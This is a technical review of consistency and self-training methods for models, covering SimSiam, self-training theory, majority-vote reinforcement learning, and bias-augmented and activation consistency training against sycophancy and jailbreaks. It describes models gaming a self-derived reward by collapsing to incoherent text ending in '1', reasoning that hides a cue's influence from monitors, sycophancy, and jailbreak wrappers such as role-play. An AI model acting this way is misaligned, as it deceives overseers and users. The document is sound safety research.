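Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations of a language model's hidden layers instead of its embeddings. Casper and colleagues presented it in 2024 as a defense against failures that developers have not foreseen, and Sheshadri and colleagues reported that it made language models more robust to persistent harmful behaviors. More recent work has tried to reduce the computation it requires. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a better balance between robustness and computation than training all of a model's weights. But it tested classifiers built on language models and left open-ended generation for later work, so its results don't show how the training affects a chatbot's responses.

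Perturbing embeddings or activations avoids the need to write altered prompts, but it is a poor substitute for them. A slightly altered embedding usually matches no word, and a user who can only type text cannot produce it. For this reason, Miyato and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they no longer intended their text method as a defense, only as a way to make classifiers more accurate. A guarantee for every embedding within 0.00001 of a prompt would in practice cover only the original prompt. These perturbations also change only the numbers for words already present. However large ε is, they cannot add new words, as a jailbreak or a misleading cue does when, for example, "I like 5" follows "What is 2+2?"

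The distance between word embeddings is also an unreliable measure of how similar the words are in meaning. In the IMDb classifier trained without perturbations, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good", presumably because the two appear in similar sentences. An ε large enough to reach a synonym of "good" could therefore also reach its opposite. After VAT, "bad" fell to 21st place, so training on labeled reviews with adversarial perturbations can separate words that matter for the task. But the reviews were labeled only as positive or negative, and this gives no reason to expect the same training to separate, say, two chemicals of which only one is dangerous.

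Smoothing may make a model less likely to change its answer over trivial differences in wording, and SMART's results on ANLI are consistent with that. Like R-Drop, though, it does not replace training on actual user opinions and fictional frames, and someone has to judge whether each of these leaves the right answer unchanged. VAT's central idea, training on the change that affects the model most, can still apply if the search runs over real wordings, as it does when developers train an attacker against the defended model. The search then needs a check that each rewording preserves the request's meaning, in place of a limit on distance. Without that check, the search will favor rewordings that alter the request itself, and the model will learn to ignore differences that should change its response. This can cause over-refusal if a model learns to refuse every request in a fictional frame,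 including the harmless ones.

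## When training on a model's own answers corrects errors or collapses

A network can trivially satisfy a consistency loss by giving the same output for every input. True labels discourage this, since a network that always answers "horse" incurs a loss on every labeled deer. A fixed teacher also discourages it, without labels, provided its targets differ from input to input. A balance term penalizes the network for using one class too often. A stop-gradient protects less well, because a target that comes from the network being trained still changes from one step to the next. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes self-consistency as a general training goal for language models and recommends combining it with an ordinary loss or reward based on the ground truth to prevent trivial solutions.

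### SimSiam and the stop-gradient

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, tested how much a stop-gradient can do when there are no labels at all. Their method, SimSiam, makes two randomly altered copies of each photograph. An encoder turns the copies into two lists of 2,048 numbers, z₁ and z₂. A small additional network, the predictor h, then maps each list to a prediction of the other, so p₁ = h(z₁) should match z₂ and p₂ = h(z₂) should match z₁. The loss is

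L = −½ cos(p₁, z₂) − ½ cos(p₂, z₁)

where cos is 1 if two lists point in the same direction, and a stop-gradient holds z₁ and z₂ constant wherever they serve as targets. The lowest possible loss is −1, which an encoder can reach by producing the same list for every photograph.

To measure what the encoder had learned, Chen and He froze it and trained a linear classifier on its outputs, using the ImageNet labels. The classifier's accuracy was 67.7%. When they removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, the loss quickly fell to −1, the outputs became constant, and the accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

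However, the stop-gradient did not work without the predictor, and accuracy was again 0.1%. Without the predictor, the loss compares z₁ with a constant z₂ and z₂ with a constant z₁. The two gradients add up to half the gradient of the loss with no stop-gradient, so each side can still move towards the other. FixMatch's accuracy also fell to 12% with two weakly altered copies, even though its target passed no gradient.

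The targets still worked when Chen and He computed them in advance and reused them for a whole epoch, and reusing them for 10 or 100 steps slightly improved accuracy. An averaged teacher like Mean Teacher's was useful but unnecessary. After 800 epochs, SimSiam reached 71.3% without one, while BYOL, a similar method that uses one, reached 74.3%.

The reason SimSiam avoids collapse is less clear. Chen and He suggest that it alternates between fitting the network to the current targets and updating those targets, but they acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the outputs stay varied. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) attributes this variety to a part of the gradient that pushes outputs away from their common average.

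### How a student can outperform its teacher

A model can avoid collapse without correcting its errors. However, students trained on a teacher's guesses often do better than the teacher. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that this can happen if the examples the teacher mislabeled have enough correctly labeled neighbors.

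Let B(x) be the set of all inputs within a small distance of some augmentation of x. Two inputs are neighbors if their sets overlap, meaning that the same altered image could have come from either. For a group of inputs V, let N(V) be the group together with all its neighbors. A class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every group V that makes up at most a share a of the class satisfies

P(N(V)) ≥ min(c × P(V), 1)

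where P is the share of the class. With c = 5, for example, a group containing 2% of all horse photographs must have a neighborhood containing at least 10% of them.

The classes must also be separated. Let μ be an upper limit on the share of inputs for which some member of B(x) has a different true label from x. A stronger augmentation usually raises c by creating more neighbors, but it can also raise μ.

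The theorem requires the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of each class. If ā is its largest share of errors in any class, groups up to size ā must expand by a factor above 3. From here on, c is either that factor or 1/ā, whichever is smaller. The student minimizes

(c + 1)/(c − 1) × disagreement + 2c/(c − 1) × inconsistency

where disagreement is the share of inputs on which the student and teacher differ, and inconsistency is the share for which some member of B(x) gets a different label from x. The student's error then satisfies

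student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

At c = 3 the bound would promise no improvement. At c = 5 it halves the teacher's error and adds 2.5μ.

Suppose a teacher labels 100 photographs of horses and calls 20 of them deer. No augmentation turns a horse into a deer, so μ is zero. Each mislabeled photograph has four correctly labeled neighbors, which it shares with no other mislabeled photograph, so a group of k mislabeled photographs has a neighborhood of 5k, including the group itself. The proof requires expansion only for groups of mislabeled inputs, so c is 5, and the weights in the student's loss are 1.5 for disagreement and 2.5 for inconsistency.

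A student that copies the teacher never disagrees with it. But each mislabeled photograph shares an altered copy with a photograph labeled "horse", and the student's label for that copy can match only one of the two. At least 20 photographs are therefore inconsistent, so the loss is at least 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.50. A student that labels everything "horse" is consistent and disagrees with the teacher on 20 photographs, for a loss of 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.30. Labeling everything "deer" is also consistent, but the loss is 1.5 × 0.80 = 1.20. Labeling everything "horse" therefore gives the lowest loss, and it corrects all 20 of the teacher's errors.

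The theorem guarantees only that at most 10 errors remain, because it allows mislabeled photographs to be neighbors of one another. A fully consistent student that keeps k of the wrong labels must also call their whole neighborhood deer, which is at least 5k photographs. At most 20 of those were already mislabeled, so the student overturns at least 5k − 20 correct labels. If k is above 5, the number of overturned labels is more than k, and the student disagrees with the teacher more than it would by labeling everything "horse". So at most 5 of the original errors survive, and by the same count there are at most 5 new ones.

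Now suppose the 20 mislabeled photographs are neighbors only of one another. A student that copies the teacher's labels agrees with the teacher and labels neighbors consistently, so its loss is zero and all 20 errors remain. Suppose instead that the 20 also have ten correctly labeled neighbors, and that none of these 30 photographs has a neighbor outside the group. The student can make the group consistent by changing ten labels to "deer" or 20 to "horse". Changing ten causes less disagreement with the teacher, so the number of errors rises from 20 to 30.

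The effect of training for agreement therefore depends on where the errors lie as well as how many there are. If a model answers a question wrongly in one wording but correctly in most others, this training can correct the error. It leaves a mistake in place when the model makes it in every wording, because there are no correct answers to agree with.

Wei and colleagues also prove a version with no teacher. It requires each class's share of the predictions to exceed at least twice the inconsistency. The trivial solution fails this requirement because its inconsistency is zero and some classes also have a share of zero.

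Expansion is an assumption about all possible inputs, not the training set, whose photographs are too far apart to be neighbors. The argument therefore relies on the network generalizing from its training examples. To check the expansion assumption, Wei and colleagues searched among images from BigGAN, an image generator, and found correctly classified neighbors for typical misclassified images. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's labels are fixed in advance, but they weren't in the first attempts to apply the idea to language models.

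### Prompt consistency training

Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained a language model to agree with itself without using labels in the loss. They used T0, an early model fine-tuned to follow written task descriptions, in a version with 3 billion parameters. Each of their 11 test datasets came with 4 to 15 different wordings of its task. For an unlabeled input x, the loss for a random pair of wordings i and j was

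−Σ q(y | x, i) log p(y | x, j), summed over the possible answers y

with a stop-gradient on q. Every wording served as teacher in some pairs and as student in others, so all the targets changed during training.

To detect collapse, Zhou and colleagues tracked Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among several raters:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the share of wording pairs that give the same answer to an input, averaged over the inputs. E is the agreement expected if each wording picked answers at random with the frequencies seen in the whole dataset. For a yes-or-no task with evenly split answers, E is 0.5, so 90% agreement gives κ = 0.8. If 95% of all answers are "yes", E is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so 91% agreement gives only κ ≈ 0.05. Kappa fell steadily whenever the model collapsed, so the researchers kept the saved version from just before the fall began.

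Their other safeguard was to use LoRA instead of training all the weights. The table gives accuracy in percent on four of the datasets, with the model's predictions averaged over all wordings.

| Training | RTE | CB | COPA | WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (T0) | 64.6 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 69.2 |
| All weights | 59.6 | 8.9 | 54.0 | 36.5 |
| LoRA | 54.0 | 44.6 | 82.7 | 36.5 |
| All weights, version chosen by kappa | 75.8 | 35.7 | 80.0 | 71.2 |
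| LoRA, version chosen by kappa | 75.2 | 47.6 | 82.7 | 58.3 |

Training all the weights without using kappa made the model collapse on almost every dataset. Its accuracy on CB was 8.9%, far below guessing among the three possible answers, which suggests that the model settled on the rarest one. The stop-gradient evidently gave little protection against collapse when every wording was both teacher and student.

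With both safeguards, accuracy rose on 9 of the 11 datasets. The largest gain, 10.6 points on RTE, is also the least reliable, because Zhou and colleagues tuned their training settings on the same labeled examples they used to measure accuracy. On WSC, accuracy fell by 10.9 points because the version chosen using kappa was poor, although training had produced a better one earlier. Like mutual information, kappa can detect collapse but not errors.

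On the two datasets where Zhou and colleagues varied the amount of data, ten unlabeled examples produced a large gain, and more examples added little. This suggests that the training mostly helped the model apply what it already knew. In support of this reading, *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) later found that the consensus across wordings was unreliable on datasets where Qwen2.5-3B had started out weak, and that Zhou and colleagues' method could even reduce agreement.

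### Rewarding the majority answer

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several responses to a prompt, each response gets a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics problems, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches a known answer. In 2025, two groups replaced the known answer with the model's most common answer. If 12 of 32 responses to a problem give the answer 7 and no other answer is as common, those 12 get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The most common answer is a pseudo-label, and random sampling serves as the augmentation.

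In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models with this reward on each test set's questions, without the answers. AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
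| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The trained models also became more accurate than the labels they started with. On AMC, the average accuracy of a smaller Qwen model's responses after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to updating the labels, since a better model produces better votes. The gains were smaller on harder problems. The same model improved by 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and by 17 on the hardest.

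More surprisingly, training worked on AIME 2024 even though the majority answer was initially right on only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the majority answer even when it was wrong, so they correctly got a reward of 0. But only about 13% of the model's responses were right before training, so giving every response a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time. And whenever the majority answer is wrong, every response that gets a reward of 1 is wrong.

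According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unclear when such rewards work. The paper proposes looking at whole batches of problems, because errors that point in different directions on different problems may largely cancel out, while errors with a shared component add up.

### How the majority reward collapses

A shared error did appear in longer runs. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same kind of reward on three collections of problems and tested it on others. On two of the collections, the model's peak accuracy matched what it reached when trained with the true answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,400 problems, accuracy at first rose just as fast, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then fell sharply, while accuracy kept improving in training with the true answers.

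The majority reward jumped while accuracy fell. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1. This is the trivial solution again. When all 32 responses to a problem end in 1, the majority answer is 1 and every response gets the full reward. Solving every problem correctly would earn the same reward but is much harder to learn.

Shafayat and colleagues included a penalty for moving away from the original model, but at 0.001 times the KL divergence, it was too small to prevent the collapse. If the original model ends one in 1,000 responses with 1, a new model that always does so can have a KL divergence as low as log(1,000), or about 6.9. The penalty is then only about 0.007, while the reward can rise by almost 1.

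The number of problems also matters. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy leveled off and stayed high. Their method bases each update on the difference between a response's reward and the average reward of the other responses to the same problem. Once all the responses to a problem agree, that difference is zero and training on the problem stops. The model can settle on a separate answer for each of 30 problems, but with thousands, new problems keep pushing it towards agreement, and giving the same answer to all of them becomes the easier way to reach agreement. This probably explains why Zuo and colleagues, whose mathematics test sets had at most 500 problems, saw such stable gains.

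*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the effect of dataset size to a direction in the model's weights that many problems share. Removing this direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. Before training, the paper's method could rank runs by their risk of collapse, but its yes-or-no forecasts were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

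Other rewards that a model derives from its own outputs, such as its confidence, have the same weakness. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared several of them in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* and found that accuracy rose and then fell with every one. The timing depended mainly on the starting model, particularly on whether its confident answers tended to be right. Their explanation is that these rewards only sharpen the preferences a model already has. If a model answers a problem correctly in 40% of its responses and gives a particular wrong answer in 35%, sharpening pushes the correct answer's share towards 100%, but if the two shares are swapped, sharpening pushes it towards zero.

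### Attempts to prevent it

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the model collapses. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so a labeled sample of 1% of DAPO was enough to find a good stopping point. They also tried training on only the third of the problems where the model's answers agreed most, which can be selected without labels. The model did not collapse in three passes through this subset, and it did about as well as a model trained on all of DAPO with the true answers. However, the reward was close to its maximum almost from the start, so the model may have had little left to learn. Shafayat and colleagues note that longer training could still lead to collapse.

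Several methods from 2026 withhold the reward when the vote looks unreliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only if it has enough votes and a clear lead over the runner-up, much as FixMatch skips images below its confidence threshold. This matters especially for GRPO, the algorithm that Zuo and colleagues used, which subtracts the average reward for a problem and divides by the standard deviation. If a share f of the responses gets a reward of 1, each of them is reinforced with strength

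(1 − f) / √(f(1 − f)) = √((1 − f)/f)

The strength is 0.5 when the most common answer has 80% of the votes and 2 when it has 20%, so a narrow, doubtful lead gets four times as strong a push per response as a solid one.

A correct majority vote can also become wrong during training. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a period in which the correct answer loses its majority, after which the reward discourages it. For each problem, the paper's method monitors the leading answer's vote share and how often the leading answer has recently changed.

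The label can also come from somewhere other than the model's current responses to the same prompt. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes two such methods. Self-Harmony collects answers to the original question and to reworded versions of it, then picks the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its frequencies in the two sets. An answer with 60% of the votes on the original question but 10% on the rewordings scores 0.17, so it ranks below one with 35% on both, which scores 0.35. Co-rewarding compares answers across rewordings, takes the majority answer from a slowly changing teacher, or does both. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) gives the formula for that teacher, whose weights are a running average of the model's weights, as in Mean Teacher.

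Neither method can correct a mistake that persists across rewordings and over time. For that, the reward needs information from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an external tool before the vote, so a popular wrong answer can lose. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used the true answers to drop every problem where the majority was wrong, which substantially reduced collapse. This filter requires labels, but the result supports the paper's case for labelling a few problems where the majority is most likely to be wrong. He et al. saw sustained improvement when the reward came from verifying answers in domains where checking is easier than solving.

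### Fixed and moving targets

Shafayat and colleagues also tested the effect of updating the labels. They computed the original model's majority answer to each DAPO problem once and trained on those answers throughout. The model reached about the same accuracy as with updated labels, and training was much more stable.

Stored labels change which behavior earns the most reward. A model that always answers 1 is rewarded only on problems whose stored label is 1. With updated labels, it gets the full reward on every problem, because its own responses determine the labels. Errors in stored labels can still spread to neighboring problems, as in the example of the 30 horses, but learning a wrong answer does not create more wrong labels. A slowly changing teacher delays the feedback from the model's answers to its labels but does not remove it, because the teacher eventually follows the student.

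Stored labels don't improve as the model does. Zuo and colleagues consider this improvement essential to their results, but Shafayat and colleagues compared stored and updated labels directly and found little difference in peak accuracy. They tested only one model and one collection of problems, so updating the labels may help more in other settings.

Bias-augmented consistency training also uses stored targets, so a model that drifts towards refusing everything has a higher loss on every prompt whose stored response is a helpful answer. How much this protects against over-refusal depends on how many such prompts the training data contain.

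## Training language models to ignore leading questions and jailbreak text

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, a format called chain-of-thought. This reasoning can leave out what determined the answer. For example, if a user suggests a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, a model may adopt it and argue for it without mentioning the suggestion. Chua and colleagues designed bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) to reduce such reasoning without anyone having to know the correct answers or check the arguments.

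### Training on a single cue

Chua and colleagues worked mainly with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained it to give the same reasoning and answer when a user suggested an answer as it gave without the suggestion. The questions came from science exams and other reasoning tests. User suggestions were the only kind of cue in the training data, but they varied in wording, content and position. GPT-4 wrote 64 phrasings, some versions rejected the correct answer instead of endorsing a wrong one, and the suggestion appeared at different places in the prompt. Half of the training data consisted of ordinary instructions, so that the model would keep following them.

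The researchers then tested the model on new question sets, with the suggested answer and with eight other cues. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model gave the answer a cue favored when the cue was present than when it was absent. Two of the cues, "Are you sure?" and the order of responses, favor no particular answer, so their rows show how often the model changed its answer. The control is the same model fine-tuned only on clean prompts.

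| Cue | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23.0 | 16.5 | 3.1 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 49.5 | 38.6 | 17.0 |
| An example in the prompt has a wrong answer | 35.5 | 27.5 | 10.3 |
| A black square marks the right answer in the examples and a wrong one in the question | 51.7 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| Prompt contains a trivial fact about a wrong option | 13.5 | 11.7 | 5.7 |
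| Examples judge bets by their outcome instead of their odds | 34.4 | 33.4 | 25.0 |
| A wrong answer appears as the model's own earlier reply | 33.2 | 31.5 | 24.5 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 66.8 | 72.0 | 59.2 |
| Two responses to compare appear in the opposite order | 51.2 | 48.2 | 48.6 |

(An appendix table in the paper swaps the labels of the fact and argument rows, as its discussion of the argument results makes clear.)

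BCT removed 86% of the effect of the suggested answer. It reduced the average effect of the other eight cues by 37%, from 42.5 points to 26.6, but about a third of that reduction also appeared in the control. BCT removed about two thirds or more of the effect of "Are you sure?" and of the wrong example, where, as with the suggested answer, a user seems to doubt a right answer or accept a wrong one. It did little to reduce the effect of an argument for a wrong answer, and it did no better than the control at reducing the effect of response order.

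BCT also didn't make the model's answers more consistent when GPT-4 reworded the questions. Across ten wordings of each question, the average entropy of the answers (zero if the answer never changes) was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either BCT or the control. So although training a model to ignore one kind of cue helps with some other cues, it doesn't make the model insensitive to irrelevant features in general.

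A small amount of training gave most of the benefit. When BCT examples made up 2% of 100,000 training examples, the average effect of the eight other cues fell by 34%. Training on answers without written reasoning reduced this effect by 30%, even though the test prompts asked for reasoning.

Some biased reasoning contains obvious contradictions, which a reader could catch without knowing the answer. Chua and colleagues were more concerned about coherent arguments that still reach the suggested answer. They took a sample of 971 responses, automatically filtered out the unbiased ones, and rated the remaining 439 by hand without knowing which model had written each one. Coherent biased arguments made up 27% of all sampled responses from the original model, 22% from the control model and 15% from the model trained with BCT.

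Accuracy on clean prompts was 62.9% before training, 61.1% for the control and 61.5% after BCT. The clearest drawback was a mild form of the excessive invariance seen in adversarially trained networks. On tasks such as repeating a sentence with its mistakes intact, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% after BCT, compared with 49.5% for the control.

BCT did less well in a test on newer models. Imran and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, to ignore arguments for wrong answers. They then tested both models with that cue and five others on much harder questions, from Humanity's Last Exam. BCT reduced the effect of the training cue on both models. It also reduced the average effect of the other five cues on Llama, but not on GPT-OSS, mainly because GPT-OSS became more likely to defend a wrong answer presented as its own earlier reply.

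They also found that BCT can hide a cue's influence without removing it. When the cue had changed the answer, both models mentioned it much less often after BCT. The stored response comes from a prompt without the cue, so it never mentions one, and training penalizes any response that does. This makes the written reasoning less useful for monitoring the model. Chua and colleagues had little chance of seeing this effect because GPT-3.5 almost never mentioned the cues even before BCT.

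### Matching words or activations

Irpan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, applied BCT to jailbreaks as well as sycophancy. They used four of Google's open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model, with its reasoning mode turned off. For each clean prompt, the starting model generates a response y. Training then minimizes

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens of y), summed over the tokens yₜ of the response

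Suppose the model answers "4" to "What is 2+2?" but gives "4" a probability of only 20% when the user adds that they like 5. The loss for that token is −log 0.2, or 1.61, and training reduces it by making "4" more likely. Irpan and colleagues trained the model on each pair once.

They also introduced a second method, activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal state instead of its words. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer adds its result to a running list of numbers for that token, called the residual stream, and the last layer's version determines the prediction of the next token. The ACT loss is

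L = average over layers l and matching tokens t of ‖h(wrapped, l, t) − h₀(clean, l, t)‖²

Here h is the residual stream in the model being trained, h₀ is the residual stream in the starting model, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences. For example, the squared distance between (1, 2) and (1, 0) is 4. A stop-gradient holds h₀ constant. Unlike SimSiam's targets, ACT's come from fixed weights and differ from prompt to prompt, so the loss would be high if the model produced identical activations for every prompt.

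Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could help. They recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on a clean question, then ran the model on the wrapped question, replaced its activations with the recorded ones (activation patching), and let it respond normally. The model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time with patching, compared with 49% without it. Patching only layer 20 gave 65%, so they decided to train on every layer.

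Irpan, Turner and colleagues attribute the remaining 14% to ordinary mistakes or to the model attending to the cue while it writes its response. It is unclear how much of the prompt they patched. The paper's main text describes patching every position, but a diagram and their blog post describe patching only the ending the two prompts share.

When they trained ACT on all token positions, the result was "divergent behavior", which they don't explain further, so they matched only the longest ending that the two prompts share. A likely reason for the divergence is that many positions have no real counterpart. If the prompts are aligned at their ends, a cue at the front is paired with padding, and a cue at the end shifts every earlier token so that it is paired with the wrong one.

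The prompts "I like 5. What is 2+2?" and "What is 2+2?" both end with the whole question. The question's activations differ between the two prompts because a token's activations depend on the tokens before it. If the added text comes last, as in "What is 2+2? I like 5.", the shared ending may be only the marker that closes the prompt, which leaves ACT much less to match. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens ACT against jailbreaks that add text at the end, although ACT still made those jailbreaks succeed less often.

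### How BCT corresponds to the classifier methods

The parts of BCT have close counterparts in Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA) and FixMatch, but each part differs in at least one way that affects training. The filter in the table is the one Irpan and colleagues used for jailbreaks.

| Part | UDA and FixMatch | BCT | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy input | Original or weakly altered input | Clean prompt | FixMatch draws a new weak alteration each time, while the clean prompt never varies |
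| Hard input | Strongly altered copy | Wrapped prompt | Image operations are random, while wrappers aim at a known weakness |
| Teacher | Current weights, held constant for one step | Initial weights, held constant throughout | BCT's teacher neither improves nor drifts |
| Target | Sharpened prediction or single class | A whole response | The response also fixes wording, tone and length |
| Filter | Confidence above 0.8 (UDA on CIFAR-10) or at least 0.95 (FixMatch) | Model refuses the clean prompt but answers the wrapped one | BCT's filter depends on a judgment of right behavior instead of confidence |
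| True labels | On a few examples | None | No loss term corrects a wrong target |

The most important difference is the filter. FixMatch filters by confidence alone, without using the correct label, so a 97% prediction of "horse" passes even if the photograph shows a deer. Irpan and colleagues used only harmful requests as clean prompts, so they knew in advance that the right response was to refuse. If the model confidently complied with one of these requests, a confidence threshold would keep the pair, and BCT would then train the model to comply with the wrapped version too. Their filter drops the pair, in effect supplying the single label "refuse" for the whole dataset.

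The consistency loss can't show whether a model is safe, because it is just as low for a model that is consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studies how such training can worsen faults a model already has.

The other half of the filter keeps only the pairs on which the jailbreak works, meaning that the model answers the wrapped prompt. FixMatch has no such requirement, so it also trains on images that the model already classifies consistently, although these add little to the loss.

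The sycophancy experiments could not use the same shortcut because no single response is right for every multiple-choice question. In these experiments, BCT also trains on questions that the model gets wrong without any cue. Irpan and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that relied on correct answers. When the model's own answer is wrong, BCT teaches it to give that answer instead of the user's, which makes it less sycophantic but no more accurate.

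The fixed teacher avoids the feedback loop that made majority-vote training collapse. However, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that models tend to memorize the surface form of stored responses.

### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues built their sycophancy training set from the same datasets as Chua and colleagues and tested on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They compared BCT and ACT with two other ways of training on wrapped prompts. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on responses that Chua and colleagues had generated with GPT-3.5, an older model. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected response to the same prompt. The preferred response was the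 model's answer to the clean prompt, and the rejected one was its answer to the wrapped prompt. This makes DPO a variant of BCT that also trains the model away from its current bad response.

In each cell, the first number is how often the model avoided the user's wrong answer, and the second is its accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions, both in percent.

| Model | Before training | GPT-3.5 responses | DPO | ACT | BCT |
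|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

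On the three larger Gemma models, BCT and ACT both raised avoidance of the wrong answer by 10 to 12 points without reducing accuracy. Gemini, which already avoided it 86% of the time, gained 3 points from BCT and less than 1 from ACT, and its accuracy fell slightly with both. DPO was the best method on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic.

The avoidance score is limited because it counts every time the model picks the suggested answer, even when it would have made the same mistake without the suggestion. The experiments also lacked a control trained only on clean prompts, so some of the improvement could come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions, and so may the small gains in accuracy. ACT raised accuracy on three models even though it never trains on a response. Irpan and colleagues suggest that it may prepare the model for the question format or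 help it focus on relevant facts.

On Gemma 2 2B, patching raised avoidance by 37 points and ACT raised it by only 15, so training seems to have only partly reproduced the patched state. Restricting the training to the second half of the layers lowered avoidance from 64% to 60% but raised accuracy from 58.6% to 60.0%.

ACT and BCT score similarly but seem to teach the model different things. Irpan and colleagues tracked each method's loss while training Gemma 3 4B with the other. BCT made the activations on the two prompts less alike, and ACT hardly reduced the BCT loss. A model can therefore learn to give its clean response without returning to its clean internal state. The similarity in scores may also depend on the models and the test. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that ACT was the strongest method on a sycophancy test built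 from MMLU, averaged over five open models.

### Results on jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, the clean prompts were harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection. Irpan and colleagues wrapped each request in several ways, such as asking the model to play a role or placing it in a long list of harmless requests. After filtering, between 830 and 1,330 pairs remained, depending on how readily the starting model refused.

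Irpan and colleagues measured attack success rate on two other collections, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. To measure over-refusal, they used harmless prompts that look harmful, from XSTest and WildJailbreak. The table averages each pair of tests, giving first the attack success rate (lower is better) and then the share of harmless prompts that the model answered (higher is better). The older model was the previous generation of Gemma or Gemini, and they did not run the older-model comparison for Gemma 2.

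| Model | Before training | Older model's responses | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8 / 82.5 | – | 11.8 / 76.3 | 19.4 / 81.6 | 9.5 / 79.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9 / 83.9 | – | 7.6 / 80.9 | 19.1 / 85.4 | 10.5 / 81.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 / 93.8 | 11.3 / 82.8 | 22.2 / 88.7 | 57.8 / 94.8 | 27.0 / 89.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 / 95.1 | 11.8 / 76.6 | 9.9 / 81.1 | 47.5 / 97.1 | 14.7 / 91.2 |
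| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 / 93.8 | 12.6 / 85.1 | 5.8 / 73.8 | 38.1 / 88.3 | 5.7 / 75.5 |

BCT gave much stronger protection than ACT. On Gemini, BCT cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. On WildguardTest, which contains jailbreak attempts labeled by people, BCT cut the rate from 47.2% to 8.4%. The published rates combine results for wrappers used in training and new ones, so it is unclear exactly how well the protection generalizes.

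ACT did better on the Gemma 2 models, where it cut the average success rate to 19%. With ACT, all four Gemma models answered harmless prompts about as well as before or slightly better. One possible reason for its weaker protection is that it constrains only the activations of the shared ending, so the model can still attend to the wrapper's unconstrained activations while it writes.

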